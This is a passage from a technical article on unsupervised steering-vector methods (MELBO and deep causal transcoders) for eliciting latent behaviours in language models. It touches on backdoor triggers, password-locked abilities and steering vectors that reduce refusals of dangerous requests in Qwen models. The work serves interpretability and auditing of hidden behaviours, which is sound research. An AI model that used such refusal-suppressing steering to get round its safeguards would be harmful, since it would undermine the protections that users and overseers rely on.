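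To turn a LoRA into steering vectors, the experimenter averaged the difference in activations between the modified and original models at each layer. A separate language model then described how the LoRA and the steering vectors each changed the replies to 96 new prompts. The experimenter scored each pair by how closely the two sets of descriptions matched. Scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the top 5 of the 20 counted as linear and interpretable. Three had clear effects, making the model ask follow-up questions, preach and show empathy, respectively. The other two were harder to characterise. One made the model mention being an AI more often but did not generalise well, and the other produced alliterative, poetic text when its sign was reversed.

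The scores don't clearly separate success from failure. One LoRA made the model rude on almost every prompt and scored 0.80, yet its steering vectors did not reproduce the rudeness. Some behaviours may need more than a fixed push. It may also be that averaging activations is a poor way to extract the push, in which case a direct search for a steering vector might still find one that works.

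## Fitting second and higher derivatives: deep causal transcoders

The MELBO objective scores a push by how far it moves the target layer's activations, regardless of direction. Mack's next method, the deep causal transcoder (DCT), models both distance and direction. It is a small network with one hidden layer, fitted to the slice map of about ten or more transformer layers. Each hidden unit pairs an input direction, which serves as a steering vector, with an output direction at the target layer. The linear version uses only the Jacobian, and its directions are the Jacobian's singular vectors. The quadratic and exponential versions use higher derivatives, which can separate overlapping features that a singular value decomposition mixes.

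### A deep slice as a sum of shallow circuits

Mack starts from a guess about how models produce high-level behaviour. For example, a component in an early layer might write along a direction that means "a backdoor trigger is present". A few layers later, another component might read that direction, pass the result through a gate, and write along a direction that means "produce the backdoored behaviour". In a password-locked model, "the password is absent" might lead to "suppress the locked ability" in the same way. Both circuits are hypothetical.

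Circuits like these are shallow, even if their parts sit several layers apart, because each consists of one dot product, one gate and one output. Layers only add to the residual stream, so every circuit between the source and target layers contributes its own term to the change at the target. For a vector θ of length 1 and a steering norm R, the hypothesis is

Δ(Rθ) = f₁(v₁·θ)u₁ + f₂(v₂·θ)u₂ + … + ε(θ)

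Here vᵢ is the direction that circuit i reads, fᵢ is its gate, and uᵢ is the direction it writes. The remainder ε covers computation too deep to fit this form. Mack hopes that ε is small after averaging over prompts and tokens, because the effects of unimportant features fade with depth. This is a stronger assumption than MELBO's, because it treats both the direction and the size of the change at the target layer as meaningful.

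An obvious worry is that ten layers leave room for chains, in which one circuit reads what another wrote. Short chains turn out to do little harm. Suppose circuit 2 picks up a share κ = v₂·u₁ of circuit 1's output, so that its gate receives v₂·θ + κf₁(v₁·θ), with R set to 1. The matrix of second derivatives of circuit 2's output is then

f₂″(0)wwᵀ + κf₂′(0)f₁″(0)v₁v₁ᵀ, with w = v₂ + κf₁′(0)v₁

Two separate shallow circuits, one reading w and the other reading v₁, would give the same matrix, so a chain looks like a sum of shallow circuits to second order. The direction at the source layer that drives circuit 2 is w. The chain and the sum differ in their third derivatives. For a network with two or more hidden layers, *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) warns that recovering the weights from higher derivatives may become unstable.

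### Matching derivatives instead of samples

A DCT approximates the slice map by

Δ̂(θ) = α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + α₂σ(v₂·θ)u₂ + …

Each u and v has length 1, the strengths α are nonnegative, and σ(x) is x, x² or exp(x) − 1. All three choices of σ are zero at x = 0, like the slice map.

Mack fits the network by matching derivatives at θ = 0. The usual method would be to train on the results of many random pushes, but these barely overlap with any given input direction, so nearly every sample would leave the gates closed.

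The first derivatives form the Jacobian. The second derivatives form the Hessian tensor, an array with three indices, whose entry Tᵢⱼₖ is the rate at which ∂Δᵢ/∂θⱼ changes as θₖ increases. In general, the derivatives of order k form an array T⁽ᵏ⁾ with k + 1 indices. The loss compares the model's derivatives with those of the DCT at every order:

L = Σₖ (1/k!) ‖RᵏT⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖², for k = 1, 2, 3, …

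The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The factor Rᵏ appears because the DCT approximates Δ(Rθ), whose kth derivatives are Rᵏ times those of Δ. R therefore determines how heavily the loss weights higher derivatives relative to the Jacobian.

A linear DCT has no second or higher derivatives, so it can affect only the first term. A quadratic DCT can affect only the second term, so it does not fit the Jacobian. The exponential DCT has derivatives of every order, so it can affect every term.

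### What second derivatives can identify

The Hessian tensor of a quadratic unit is proportional to u⊗v⊗v, the array whose entries are uᵢvⱼvₖ. Absorbing constants into α, the fitting problem is to minimise

Σᵢⱼₖ (Tᵢⱼₖ − Σ_ℓ α_ℓ u_ℓᵢ v_ℓⱼ v_ℓₖ)²

where ℓ numbers the factors. Mathematicians call this a CP decomposition of the tensor. The model's own gates need not be quadratic for it to work. If the slice map is a sum of shallow circuits, its Hessian tensor is exactly the sum of the terms f_ℓ″(0) u_ℓ⊗v_ℓ⊗v_ℓ, whatever shape the gates have. A circuit drops out only if its gate has no curvature at zero.

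The two features from the earlier example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87), show why this can succeed where the Jacobian fails. Suppose they have quadratic gates, so that a push θ changes the target by ((a·θ)², (b·θ)²). The Hessian tensor then contains one symmetric matrix for each target coordinate, proportional to aaᵀ and bbᵀ. If the outputs pointed in other directions, each matrix would be a mixture c₁aaᵀ + c₂bbᵀ, with determinant 0.75c₁c₂. Any matrix of the form vvᵀ has determinant zero, so the only mixtures of that form are aaᵀ and bbᵀ, up to scale. The tensor therefore determines both features even though they are 60 degrees apart. A Jacobian does not, because its factors can be rotated into others that fit equally well.

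This identifiability is also limited, because a third feature in the same plane would add a third matrix. Linear combinations of three such matrices can produce every symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, so every direction v would pass the test.

Wang, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors*, give an algorithm for finding matrices of the form vvᵀ. For tensors with the Hessian's symmetry, in which the two input indices are interchangeable and the output index is separate, the method can recover up to as many factors as there are dimensions (4,096 for a stream 4,096 wide), and the factors need not be orthogonal. But it first rearranges the tensor into a matrix and decomposes that matrix, which would have about 34 billion distinct entries for a language model of this width.

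Wang and colleagues also explain why one cannot simply extract the strongest factor, subtract it and repeat. This procedure gives the singular value decomposition of a matrix, but for a general tensor, subtracting the best single factor can leave a remainder that needs more factors than the original tensor did. Their method avoids this by first changing coordinates so that the individual factors become solutions of a power iteration.

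### Orthogonalised alternating least squares

Mack needed a method that took less compute and first tried alternating least squares (ALS), the most common algorithm for CP decomposition. ALS keeps one set of vectors for each index of the tensor. With all but one set fixed, finding the best remaining set is an ordinary least-squares problem, so ALS solves for each set in turn and repeats. In Mack's first experiments, ALS often collapsed onto a few uninteresting directions.

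Sharan and Valiant (2017), in *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares*, describe a likely cause. When some factors are much stronger than others, several estimates chase the same strong factor and the weak ones are lost. Their remedy is to make the estimates orthogonal before each round of updates. Mack's version for the quadratic DCT runs as follows:

1. Take starting values for the u and v from the random-projection version of the linear DCT.
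2. Apply a QR decomposition to the input directions. The first keeps its direction, and each later one loses its components along those before it. All end up with length 1.
3. Replace each u by T(·, v, v) and each v by T(u, v, ·).
4. Rescale the u and v to length 1, then return to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the directions fixed and find the strengths α by least squares.

The dot marks the index that remains after multiplying the tensor by the given vectors. T(·, v, v) is the second derivative of the slice map along v, which can be computed with two nested forward-mode passes. T(u, v, ·) is the gradient of u·J(θ)v with respect to θ at θ = 0, which takes one forward-mode pass followed by a backward pass. Using these Hessian-vector products avoids building the tensor, which would have 69 billion entries and take up 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ten rounds with 512 factors take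 5,120 products of each kind.

Orthogonalising the estimates doesn't force the final directions to be orthogonal, because an update follows every QR step. In the two-feature example, suppose the first input direction is exactly a. The QR step moves the second to (0, 1), at right angles to a. Its output is (0, 0.75), which points only along b's output, so the next update turns the second direction to b.

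The first direction is harder to get right. The updates push it towards the largest effect, and when features overlap, that can lie between them. Here is how the result depends on the angle for two equally strong features with perpendicular outputs, if ALS starts close to one of them:

| angle between the features | error of the top singular vector | error of the first direction from orthogonalised ALS |
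|---|---|---|
| 80° | 40° | 0.3° |
| 70° | 35° | 3.3° |
| 60° | 30° | 30° |

The middle column uses linear responses and the last uses quadratic ones. At 60 degrees, the algorithm ends up at the bisector, just as the singular value decomposition does. The Hessian tensor still determines both features, so the algorithm fails despite having enough information to find them. A search for matrices of the form vvᵀ, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, would find both.

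Theorems about such algorithms therefore assume incoherence, meaning that no two factors point in nearly the same or opposite directions. The usual measure is the largest absolute dot product between any two factors, which is 0 for orthogonal factors and 0.5 for factors 60 degrees apart.

Sharan and Valiant's published algorithm keeps separate estimates for the two input indices. Mack keeps one and updates u and v simultaneously, which saves computation, but Sharan and Valiant's proof does not cover this change. Mack also tried orthogonalising the output directions, which was less stable and gave less interesting results. Mack thinks this is probably because many input directions lead to a smaller number of output directions.

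### How far the theorems reach

CP decomposition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A best approximation with a given number of factors may not exist, since a sequence of ever better approximations can have a limit that needs more factors. Guarantees are possible only for favourable tensors.

Sharan and Valiant prove that their algorithm recovers all k factors with high probability if the incoherence measure, multiplied by the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, is much less than 1/k². Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d, so when the strengths are similar, the theorem covers fewer than about d^(1/4) random factors. For d = 4,096, that limit is about 8, while Mack fits 512 factors. The limit is only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify its constants. The proof also assumes that u and v are the same vector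 in each factor, and it applies to a variant of the algorithm that periodically replaces some of the estimates with new random ones.

Sharan and Valiant think the small number is a limit of their analysis more than of the algorithm, and their experiments support this. On random tensors with 100 dimensions and 30 factors, the algorithm recovered all the factors in almost every setting, even when their strengths were very unequal. Ordinary ALS missed many of the weaker factors.

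Other theorems allow more factors than dimensions. In *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition*, Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2022) prove that their algorithm recovers up to about d^1.5 random factors of equal strength, ignoring logarithmic terms. With d = 4,096, that is about 262,000 factors. The error bound grows with the number of factors, reaching order 1/8 at this limit. The running time grows as d^6.05, or about 7 × 10²¹ operations for the same d, ignoring constants. This theorem, too, assumes that u and v are identical, so it does not directly cover the Hessian of a slice map.

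One of Sharan and Valiant's own experiments suggests that higher-order methods don't always do better on language. They counted how often triples of common words appeared close together in Wikipedia, and decomposed the resulting tensor to get a vector for each word. On word analogies such as "puppy is to dog as kitten is to what?", the vectors from orthogonalised ALS got 38% right, compared with 30% for ordinary ALS. But an ordinary singular value decomposition of the counts for pairs of words got 48%. They could not say whether the tensor methods did worse because of sparse data, poor scaling or a lack of useful three-way structure in language.

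### Summing the derivatives of every order

Higher derivatives can separate features that are too close for the Hessian to separate. For two equally strong features with perpendicular outputs, the bisector of their input directions stops being a local maximum of the response once the angle between those directions exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 90 degrees with first derivatives alone, 60 degrees with second derivatives, 48 degrees with third and 41 degrees with fourth.

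Computing a separate tensor for each order would be hopeless, but an exponential DCT makes it unnecessary. Differentiating αexp(v·θ)u repeatedly at zero always gives α times u⊗v⊗…⊗v, with one more copy of v each time. Put this into the loss and expand the square at order k:

‖RᵏT⁽ᵏ⁾‖² − 2 Σ_ℓ α_ℓ RᵏT⁽ᵏ⁾(u_ℓ, v_ℓ, …, v_ℓ) + Σ_ℓₘ α_ℓαₘ(u_ℓ·uₘ)(v_ℓ·vₘ)ᵏ

The first term does not depend on the DCT. In the second, T⁽ᵏ⁾(u, v, …, v) is the k-th derivative of the slice map along v, projected onto u. Multiplying by Rᵏ/k! and adding up over k gives the Taylor series of the slice map:

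Σₖ (Rᵏ/k!) T⁽ᵏ⁾(u, v, …, v) = u·Δ(Rv)

The third term contains the series x + x²/2! + x³/3! + …, which equals exp(x) − 1. So minimising the loss is the same as maximising

Σ_ℓ α_ℓ u_ℓ·Δ(Rv_ℓ) − ½ Σ_ℓₘ α_ℓαₘ(u_ℓ·uₘ)(exp(v_ℓ·vₘ) − 1)

Mack calls the first sum causal importance. It is large when adding Rv_ℓ at the source layer moves the target layer's activations far along u_ℓ. The second sum is a similarity penalty on pairs of factors that share both their input and output directions.

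Mack's published formula omits α_ℓ from the first sum and the terms with ℓ = m from the second. Without them, the formula doesn't favor the right strength for each factor, and the best α can be zero or unbounded. The mistake doesn't affect Mack's algorithm, which solves the linear equations for the strengths obtained by setting the corrected formula's derivatives with respect to α to zero.

With only one factor, the best u points along Δ(Rv) and the best strength is ‖Δ(Rv)‖/(e − 1), so fitting reduces to finding the v that maximizes ‖Δ(Rv)‖. This is the MELBO objective in its simplest form, except that a DCT averages the changes over prompts and tokens before measuring their length. The 2024 search was therefore close to fitting an exponential DCT with a single hidden unit.

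### Why derivatives at zero can describe a distant push

The loss contains only derivatives at θ = 0, but the objective scores each vector by its effect at distance R. This is possible because all the derivatives of a sufficiently well-behaved function at one point together determine its values elsewhere, even though any single derivative describes the function only locally. When the hidden units are exponential, the weights 1/k! in the loss convert the derivatives back into those values. One can evaluate the objective without computing any higher derivatives, by adding Rv to the model's activations and measuring the change.

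The derivation requires the Taylor series to converge to the slice map at distance R, so Mack assumes that R is no larger than the series' radius of convergence. Real gates limit this radius. The Taylor series of Swish around zero converges only for inputs smaller than π in absolute value. For a neuron whose input is −5, the series around that input converges for changes of up to about 5.9, which is enough to reach the region where the gate starts to open, but not much further.

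A finite radius of convergence also makes the loss infinite, because the kth derivatives grow roughly as fast as k!, so their squares still grow after division by k!. The infinite part is the first term of the expanded square, which is the same for every DCT, so differences in loss between DCTs can still be finite.

When the series does not converge to the slice map, the objective can still be computed but no longer matches the loss. In the original two-feature example, the threshold gates do not affect the derivatives at zero, so a loss built from derivatives would never detect them. The objective would detect them because it uses the measured value of Δ(Rv), which makes it more useful here than the loss it approximates.

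Using the exponential form also means assuming a particular shape for the gates. For a push of norm R along v, the output of an exponential unit is 1.72α, of which α, or 58%, is the linear response from the first derivative. A real gate could be much flatter or much steeper. But exponential units are one-sided, like many real gates. A push along −v changes the output by only −0.63α, so an exponential DCT distinguishes v from −v, unlike the linear and quadratic versions.

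### Orthogonalised gradient iteration

To fit an exponential DCT, Mack adapted orthogonalised ALS. In the quadratic case, each ALS update replaces a direction with the gradient of its causal importance, up to a constant. The same step works for the exponential objective and requires only first derivatives, taken at the steered activations. Mack named the result orthogonalised gradient iteration (OGI):

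1. Start from directions given by the random-projection version of the linear DCT.
2. Apply a QR decomposition to the input directions v.
3. For each factor, compute two gradients of u·Δ(Rv). The gradient with respect to u is Δ(Rv), the measured change at the target layer. The gradient with respect to v is R·J(Rv)ᵀu, where J(Rv) is the Jacobian of the slice map at θ = Rv instead of at zero.
4. Replace u and v with these gradients and rescale both to length 1.
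5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually about ten times.
6. Estimate the strengths as α = K⁻¹c, where c_ℓ = u_ℓ·Δ(Rv_ℓ) and K_ℓₘ = (u_ℓ·uₘ)(exp(v_ℓ·vₘ) − 1).

The projection supplies only 32 directions, so when OGI fits 512 factors, most of the starting directions are arbitrary.

Step 4 discards the old directions completely, which amounts to gradient ascent with an infinitely large step. The step still leaves v unchanged at a maximum among vectors of length 1, because the gradient with respect to v points along v there. However, the updates aren't guaranteed to converge to such a point. If the slice map were linear, the steps would be power iteration, which does converge to singular vectors.

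OGI leaves the similarity penalty out of these updates because the QR step keeps the factors apart. It also leaves out the strengths, since multiplying a gradient by a positive α makes no difference after rescaling. The QR step needs at least as many dimensions as factors, so OGI cannot fit more than 4,096 factors at once in a 4,096-dimensional stream, even though the theory allows for more features than dimensions. Sharan and Valiant got around the same limit in small experiments by fitting a first set of factors, subtracting it from the tensor and fitting another.

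The two-feature example with thresholds shows how OGI depends on R and on its starting point. If OGI starts from the two singular vectors (the bisector and its perpendicular) at R = 1, neither opens a gate, so OGI behaves like power iteration and stays there. At R = 1.2, a push along the bisector opens both gates. If the first direction starts slightly closer to a than to b, its tilt towards a at first more than doubles every two rounds, and it soon reaches a almost exactly. The QR step then places the second direction at (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on its initial sign. The next update takes (0, 1) to b and (0, −1) to −b, which leaves the gate closed and receives a small strength. An exponential DCT can distinguish the two signs, but OGI does not always find the right one.

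### Cost and missing guarantees

Fitting 512 factors in ten rounds takes 5,120 backward passes, not many more than the 4,096 needed for a full Jacobian of the same model. Each pass takes somewhat more compute, because OGI needs a new forward pass for every factor in every round, while all the backward passes for a Jacobian can share one. The QR decomposition adds little compute, at roughly a billion operations per round.

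Mack reports that the whole fit takes about 30 seconds on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a model with seven billion parameters and one training prompt. The original MELBO search finds vectors one at a time and would need between 51,200 and 512,000 backward passes to find 512 of them, while OGI processes all the factors in parallel. OGI's rapid convergence seems to depend on fitting many factors, and Mack's figure of ten rounds applies to DCTs with a sufficiently large number of them.

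Mack recommends OGI as the default method for finding latent behaviours, and *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses the exponential DCT as a baseline for its own steering method. The exponential objective is provably equivalent to the loss within the radius of convergence, but nobody has proved that OGI recovers the right directions, even when the slice map is exactly a sum of exponential units. The claim that OGI finds good solutions to that objective rests on an analogy with orthogonalised ALS and on experiments, including a preliminary one in which Mack recovered known factors from synthetic data.

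Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee for a related problem in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*. They consider a network that actually has only one hidden layer, with random input weights and a smooth activation such as a sigmoid, and compute its Hessian at many random inputs. Each Hessian is a weighted sum of the same matrices wwᵀ, one for each neuron's weight vector w, so they search the span of the Hessians for matrices of that form. They prove that this recovers all the weights of a network with D inputs and up to on the order of D² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. In principle, no method based on second derivatives can go beyond about D²/2 neurons, because at that point the matrices wwᵀ span all symmetric matrices. With D = 4,096, this limit is about 8.4 million neurons.

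Fornasier and colleagues gain information by moving away from zero, as OGI does when it evaluates gradients at Rv. However, they assume that they can query the network without noise and that they know how many neurons it has. A slice of a transformer has an unknown number of circuits and a remainder ε that may be neither small nor random. The number of queries is also a problem, since it grows at least as fast as D times the square of the number of neurons. With 4,096 inputs and 10,000 neurons, that is about 400 billion queries, ignoring constant factors.

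## Whether the directions produce coherent behaviour on new prompts

There is no proof that these searches find directions a model uses, so the case for them depends on experiments. If a vector found on one or a few prompts produces the same change in behaviour on other prompts, it has probably captured something more general than a quirk of the original prompts.

### The first demonstrations

The clearest numerical result in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* is that a vector learned from one arithmetic prompt raised a model's accuracy on questions with other numbers from 11% to 63%. Mack and Turner gave Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, a solved example followed by a question. The example set a = 6 + 2 and b = 3 + 7 and gave their product, 80, without working. The question asked for the product when a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. Without steering, the model imitated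 the example and tried to answer at once. Of the 32 vectors learned from this prompt, 7 made it reason step by step, including the one that reached 63%.

The effect varied somewhat between prompts. On the training prompt, the steered model first wrote 80, the answer to the example, then worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, 99. On another prompt, it put the whole calculation in one line. A reply counted as correct if it gave the right product anywhere in one of three set phrases, even if its first guess was wrong. Mack and Turner gave an accuracy for only one of the seven vectors. Even so, that vector clearly worked on numbers that weren't used to find it. It probably didn't improve the model's arithmetic, and just undid the effect of an example that discouraged the model from showing its working.

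Results on the larger Qwen-14B-Chat were more mixed. Mack and Turner learned 32 vectors from one dangerous request, and most only reworded the model's refusal. Of the four with more interesting effects, one moved the conversation into the video game Minecraft. When a user asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, the steered model explained how to do it in the game. When asked whether there was a diamond in the box, it talked about treasure chests. Another vector did the same with role-playing games. When asked "How can I become invisible?", the model mentioned spells, potions and implants from four of them.

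The Minecraft vector also seemed to damage some of the model's knowledge, though the evidence for this is thin. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended a bowl of raw fish, which does not work in the game. Without steering, the model correctly suggested bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. But its knowledge of the game was already patchy, because it also told the player to get the bones from cows and chickens rather than skeletons.

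The other two vectors made the model less likely to refuse. Subtracting ten times one of them made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes, and describe such requests as dangerous. If the vector merely disrupted the model, subtracting it would be unlikely to have such a specific opposite effect. Subtracting the other vector worked less well. The model answered the pie question in Chinese and said it did not know how to tie shoes.

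Mack and Turner later realised that they had used a non-standard chat format for this model. When they partially repeated the experiment with the standard format, one of the first four vectors reproduced the Minecraft effect and another again reduced refusals, so neither effect depends on the format.

Some other vectors produced replies that were only half coherent. In a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic problems, several vectors produced replies that mixed the calculation with an unrelated subject. In one, the numbers became chemical concentrations. In another, 5 + 6 became street directions, starting on 5th Street and turning left onto 6th. Mack and Turner compared these replies to dreams.

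All of these are examples that the experimenters picked and judged themselves, mostly from a handful of questions per vector.

### Four kinds of DCT on one behaviour

Mack later compared the different kinds of DCT in a larger experiment on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a model with seven billion parameters. The behaviour was refusal, and the prompts came from a public collection of 521 harmful instructions. The comparison went as follows:

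1. Shuffle the instructions and set the last 100 aside for testing.
2. Fit each kind of DCT to the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 instructions, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target.
3. Measure the refusal score of each of the 512 resulting steering vectors on the first 32 instructions. The score is the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry" at the start of the reply.
4. Take the vector with the highest average score and measure its score on the 100 test instructions.
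5. Repeat all of this for ten different shuffles.

Every vector had the same length R, which Mack set with the calibration rule described earlier. The four kinds of DCT came out in this order:

| rank | kind of DCT | what the fit uses | informative directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | changes measured at length R | up to 512 |
| 2 | quadratic | second derivatives at zero | 256, each with both signs |
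| 3 | projected linear | 32 random mixtures of first derivatives at zero | at most 32, each with both signs |
| 4 | full linear | all first derivatives at zero | 256, each with both signs |

The exponential DCT had the highest score at every sample size. Mack takes the ranking as support for the theory that models use overlapping features, because the methods that can separate such features did better.

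The exponential DCT may also have ranked first because it was the only method fitted with perturbations of the same length as the steering vectors in the test. The others used derivatives at zero. Its fit therefore already reflected the model's response at that distance, so it could have ranked first even if the model's features were all orthogonal. Refitting it at a much smaller R, while still steering at the original length, would help separate the two explanations.

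Mack acknowledges that the best projected linear vector was not much worse than the best exponential one, and suggests trying the projected version first when looking for a single prominent behaviour. Mack prefers the exponential DCT for finding as many behaviours as possible, partly because of an impression that the projected version misses many of the more unusual ones.

### How an approximate Jacobian could beat the exact one

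Mack argues that the projected version outperforms the full linear DCT because forcing the directions to be orthogonal misrepresents the model's features. But the projected version's input directions are also orthogonal to one another, so orthogonality cannot fully explain the difference.

The two-feature example from earlier suggests a more specific reason. Its top singular vector is the bisector of the features a and b, 30 degrees from each, and its second is further from both. Now replace the Jacobian by a single random mixture of its two rows. The rows point along a and b, so the mixture is

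w₁a + w₂b

with random weights w₁ and w₂. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, this vector or its negative lies within 30 degrees of a feature about 80% of the time. The approximation therefore usually lands closer to a real feature than the exact calculation does. Most disturbances move the result off the midpoint and towards one feature or the other.

Nobody has checked whether this happens in Qwen. One could test it by randomly rotating the leading exact singular vectors among themselves and seeing whether the best refusal score goes up.

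### Picking one vector out of 512

The search for directions used no labels, but Mack chose the best one with a score designed for refusal. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no such score and would have to read replies from all 512 vectors, preferably on several prompts each. The experiment shows that the list contains a vector for a known behaviour, but it does not test whether anyone would notice that vector without knowing the behaviour in advance. For refusal they probably would, because over 200 of the 512 vectors from one exponential DCT had the effect, but a behaviour that only one vector brings out would be much easier to miss.

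The comparison also didn't include random vectors. Using the same score to pick the best of 512 random vectors would have shown how much of the result comes from choosing among so many candidates.

A smaller flaw is that the 32 instructions used to choose the vector included the training instructions. The overlap grew from 2 of the 32 in the smallest runs to 16 in the largest. This favours vectors that work mainly on the training prompts, though it does not inflate the test scores, because the 100 test instructions were separate. It might partly explain why the exponential DCT scored lower with 16 training instructions than with 12. Mack suggests instead that the refusal score is an imperfect measure or that ten shuffles were too few. The error bars were wide enough that the drop may be noise.

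The refusal score depends on just two tokens at the start of a reply, but a reply can begin with "Sure" and say nothing useful, or begin with an apology and still show a large change in behaviour. Mack found an example of the second case in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a vector learned from a single dangerous request. The steered model apologised, then explained that the object named in the request was slang for a powerful chord progression. When asked about identity theft, it described playing the melody of one song over the chords of another. Mack calls the example cherry-picked, but the change was coherent and carried over to a new prompt, and a refusal score could easily fail to capture it.

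Mack did not measure fluency either, and relied on the impression that the highest-scoring vectors did not harm it. The test prompts were new but not very different from the training prompts, because both came from the same collection.

### Tones and debating styles

*Beyond Linear Steering* provides evidence from other researchers and on more behaviours. It uses exponential DCTs as a baseline on three models with three to seven billion parameters. The targets were six conversational tones, such as casual or empathetic, and ten debating styles, such as arguing from precedent. For each target, the researchers picked the one of 256 DCT vectors that most increased a classifier's probability for that target over 100 samples. Labels were again used only to select vectors.

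This experiment did include a coherence check, in which a language model rated steered text from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for the greatest vector length that kept the rating above a threshold, then used a classifier on the model's final-layer activations to measure how much each vector raised the target's probability.

With one target at a time, the DCT vectors, which are found without labels, raised this probability by 0.13 to 0.32, depending on the model and the type of target. Contrast vectors, each computed from 100 labelled pairs, raised it by 0.02 to 0.43. The DCT vectors did better in three of the five combinations of model and target type, worse in one and equally well in one. The researchers' own method, which follows the gradients of a trained classifier, beat both in all five. When the researchers averaged the DCT vectors for three targets, the gain was at most 0.07.

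The comparison may understate how well DCTs work, because the researchers fitted them over the last five layers of each model, whereas Mack recommends a slice of about ten layers that starts early. On the other hand, a change that a classifier detects in activations may not be one a reader would notice.

The DCT vectors did worse at removing a tone or style. They scored lower than contrast vectors for 15 of the 16 targets on a combined measure of strength, success and coherence, judged by a language model. This may be because a direction can induce a style without being the direction the model normally uses to produce it.

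There have been few other follow-ups. Ayyub and Strand compared MELBO vectors with singular vectors, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used them as test directions in their sensitivity experiments. A later reviewer of the 2024 work thought the core idea was sound but had not seen people use it much. So most of the evidence still comes from the people who developed the methods.

### When one fixed vector is not enough

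A steering vector that backfires on some prompts can still have a good average score. Joschka Braun studied this problem for contrast vectors in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other prompts. Some vectors worked consistently, while others had little effect or pushed some answers the wrong way.

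Two measurements on the training data predicted which steering vectors would work. The first was how closely the activation differences for individual pairs agree in direction. Suppose one behaviour has two pairs, with differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If another behaviour has differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is the same but the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector describes that behaviour badly. The second measurement was how cleanly the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector. They overlapped heavily for the behaviours where steering was unreliable.

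More data would not have helped much, because about 150 pairs were enough to determine the vector's direction for most behaviours. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction approximates the model's representation of a behaviour.

MELBO vectors and DCTs have no labelled pairs, but one could measure something similar by checking whether a vector changes the target layer's activations in the same direction on every prompt. This would be a quick way to rank vectors before anyone reads the steered text, and unlike the refusal score, it doesn't require knowing the behaviour.

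In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to use fixed vectors to reproduce the improvement that reinforcement learning had given models on tasks such as mathematics, science and coding. They trained one vector for each of a chosen set of layers and added it to the original model at every token. On most tasks, this recovered over 85% of the improvement. This makes the jump from 11% to 63% in the arithmetic experiment look less surprising, although these vectors were trained to reproduce a known improvement and the arithmetic vector was not.

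The approach worked much less well when the model to be imitated had not come from reinforcement learning and behaved too differently from the original. It also failed near the end of the network. Letting the strength of the push vary from token to token improved the results at all four late layers that Cai and colleagues tested, while a control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not. They suggest that the many nonlinear layers after an early push can adapt its effect to the context, but few such layers remain after a late push. If so, the early source layers used for MELBO and DCTs are a sensible choice.

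### Revealing a behaviour or creating one

Even when a steering vector's effect is fluent and reliable, the vector may be creating it by pushing activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes this concern precise by defining a hidden pathway as a direction or circuit that is inactive for all activations that normally occur in a given context but affects behaviour when an intervention activates it.

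A pathway may be hidden only in a given context. In a conversation about real cats, the Minecraft vector may well activate a hidden pathway, but that pathway is active whenever somebody mentions the game. The concern is with pathways that no real input activates.

One proposed safeguard is to move each edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of normal activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. However, the hull can include activations that produce abnormal outputs. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the straight line between the activations for two weekdays lies inside this hull, yet the outputs along it were far from normal.

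Distance alone is also a poor measure of how abnormal an activation is. Cai and colleagues found that their effective vectors lay mostly in directions along which normal activations vary little, where a push of a given length goes much further outside the usual range than it would in a high-variance direction. But successful reinforcement learning also shifted the models' activations in these low-variance directions, so a model can use a direction even if its normal activations vary little along it.

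It is easier to rule out the possibility that steering simply damages the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited activations in Gemma 3 at a token position that seemed to carry the model's confidence in its answer, and at the next position as a control. Both edits moved the activations about equally far from their original values but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General damage would have shown up at both positions. Random vectors of the same length serve as a similar control for MELBO, though only informally so far. Neither control rules out a hidden pathway, and Shih and colleagues showed that steering can produce the right output with vectors many times longer than the natural difference in activations.

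One reply from defenders of MELBO is that the search doesn't optimise for any particular behaviour, so it can't write facts about Minecraft or the rules of arithmetic into a vector, and these must already be in the model. This is a good argument about what a model knows or can do, but a much weaker one about what it tends to do, because a vector may combine existing knowledge and skills in a way that no prompt would. The objection therefore matters less to an evaluator testing whether a model has a dangerous ability than to an auditor trying to predict its behaviour in use.

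The other reply is that the search has recovered behaviours that experimenters planted in models. This reply is stronger, at least for behaviours of that kind, because they certainly exist without steering.

A reader of the 2024 work suggested testing an individual vector more directly by searching for text that produces activations similar to the steered ones, then checking whether somebody might plausibly write it. Finding such text would show that a real input can bring out the behaviour, but a failed search would prove little, since it may miss the kind of text that triggers a backdoor.

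## Many directions for one behaviour

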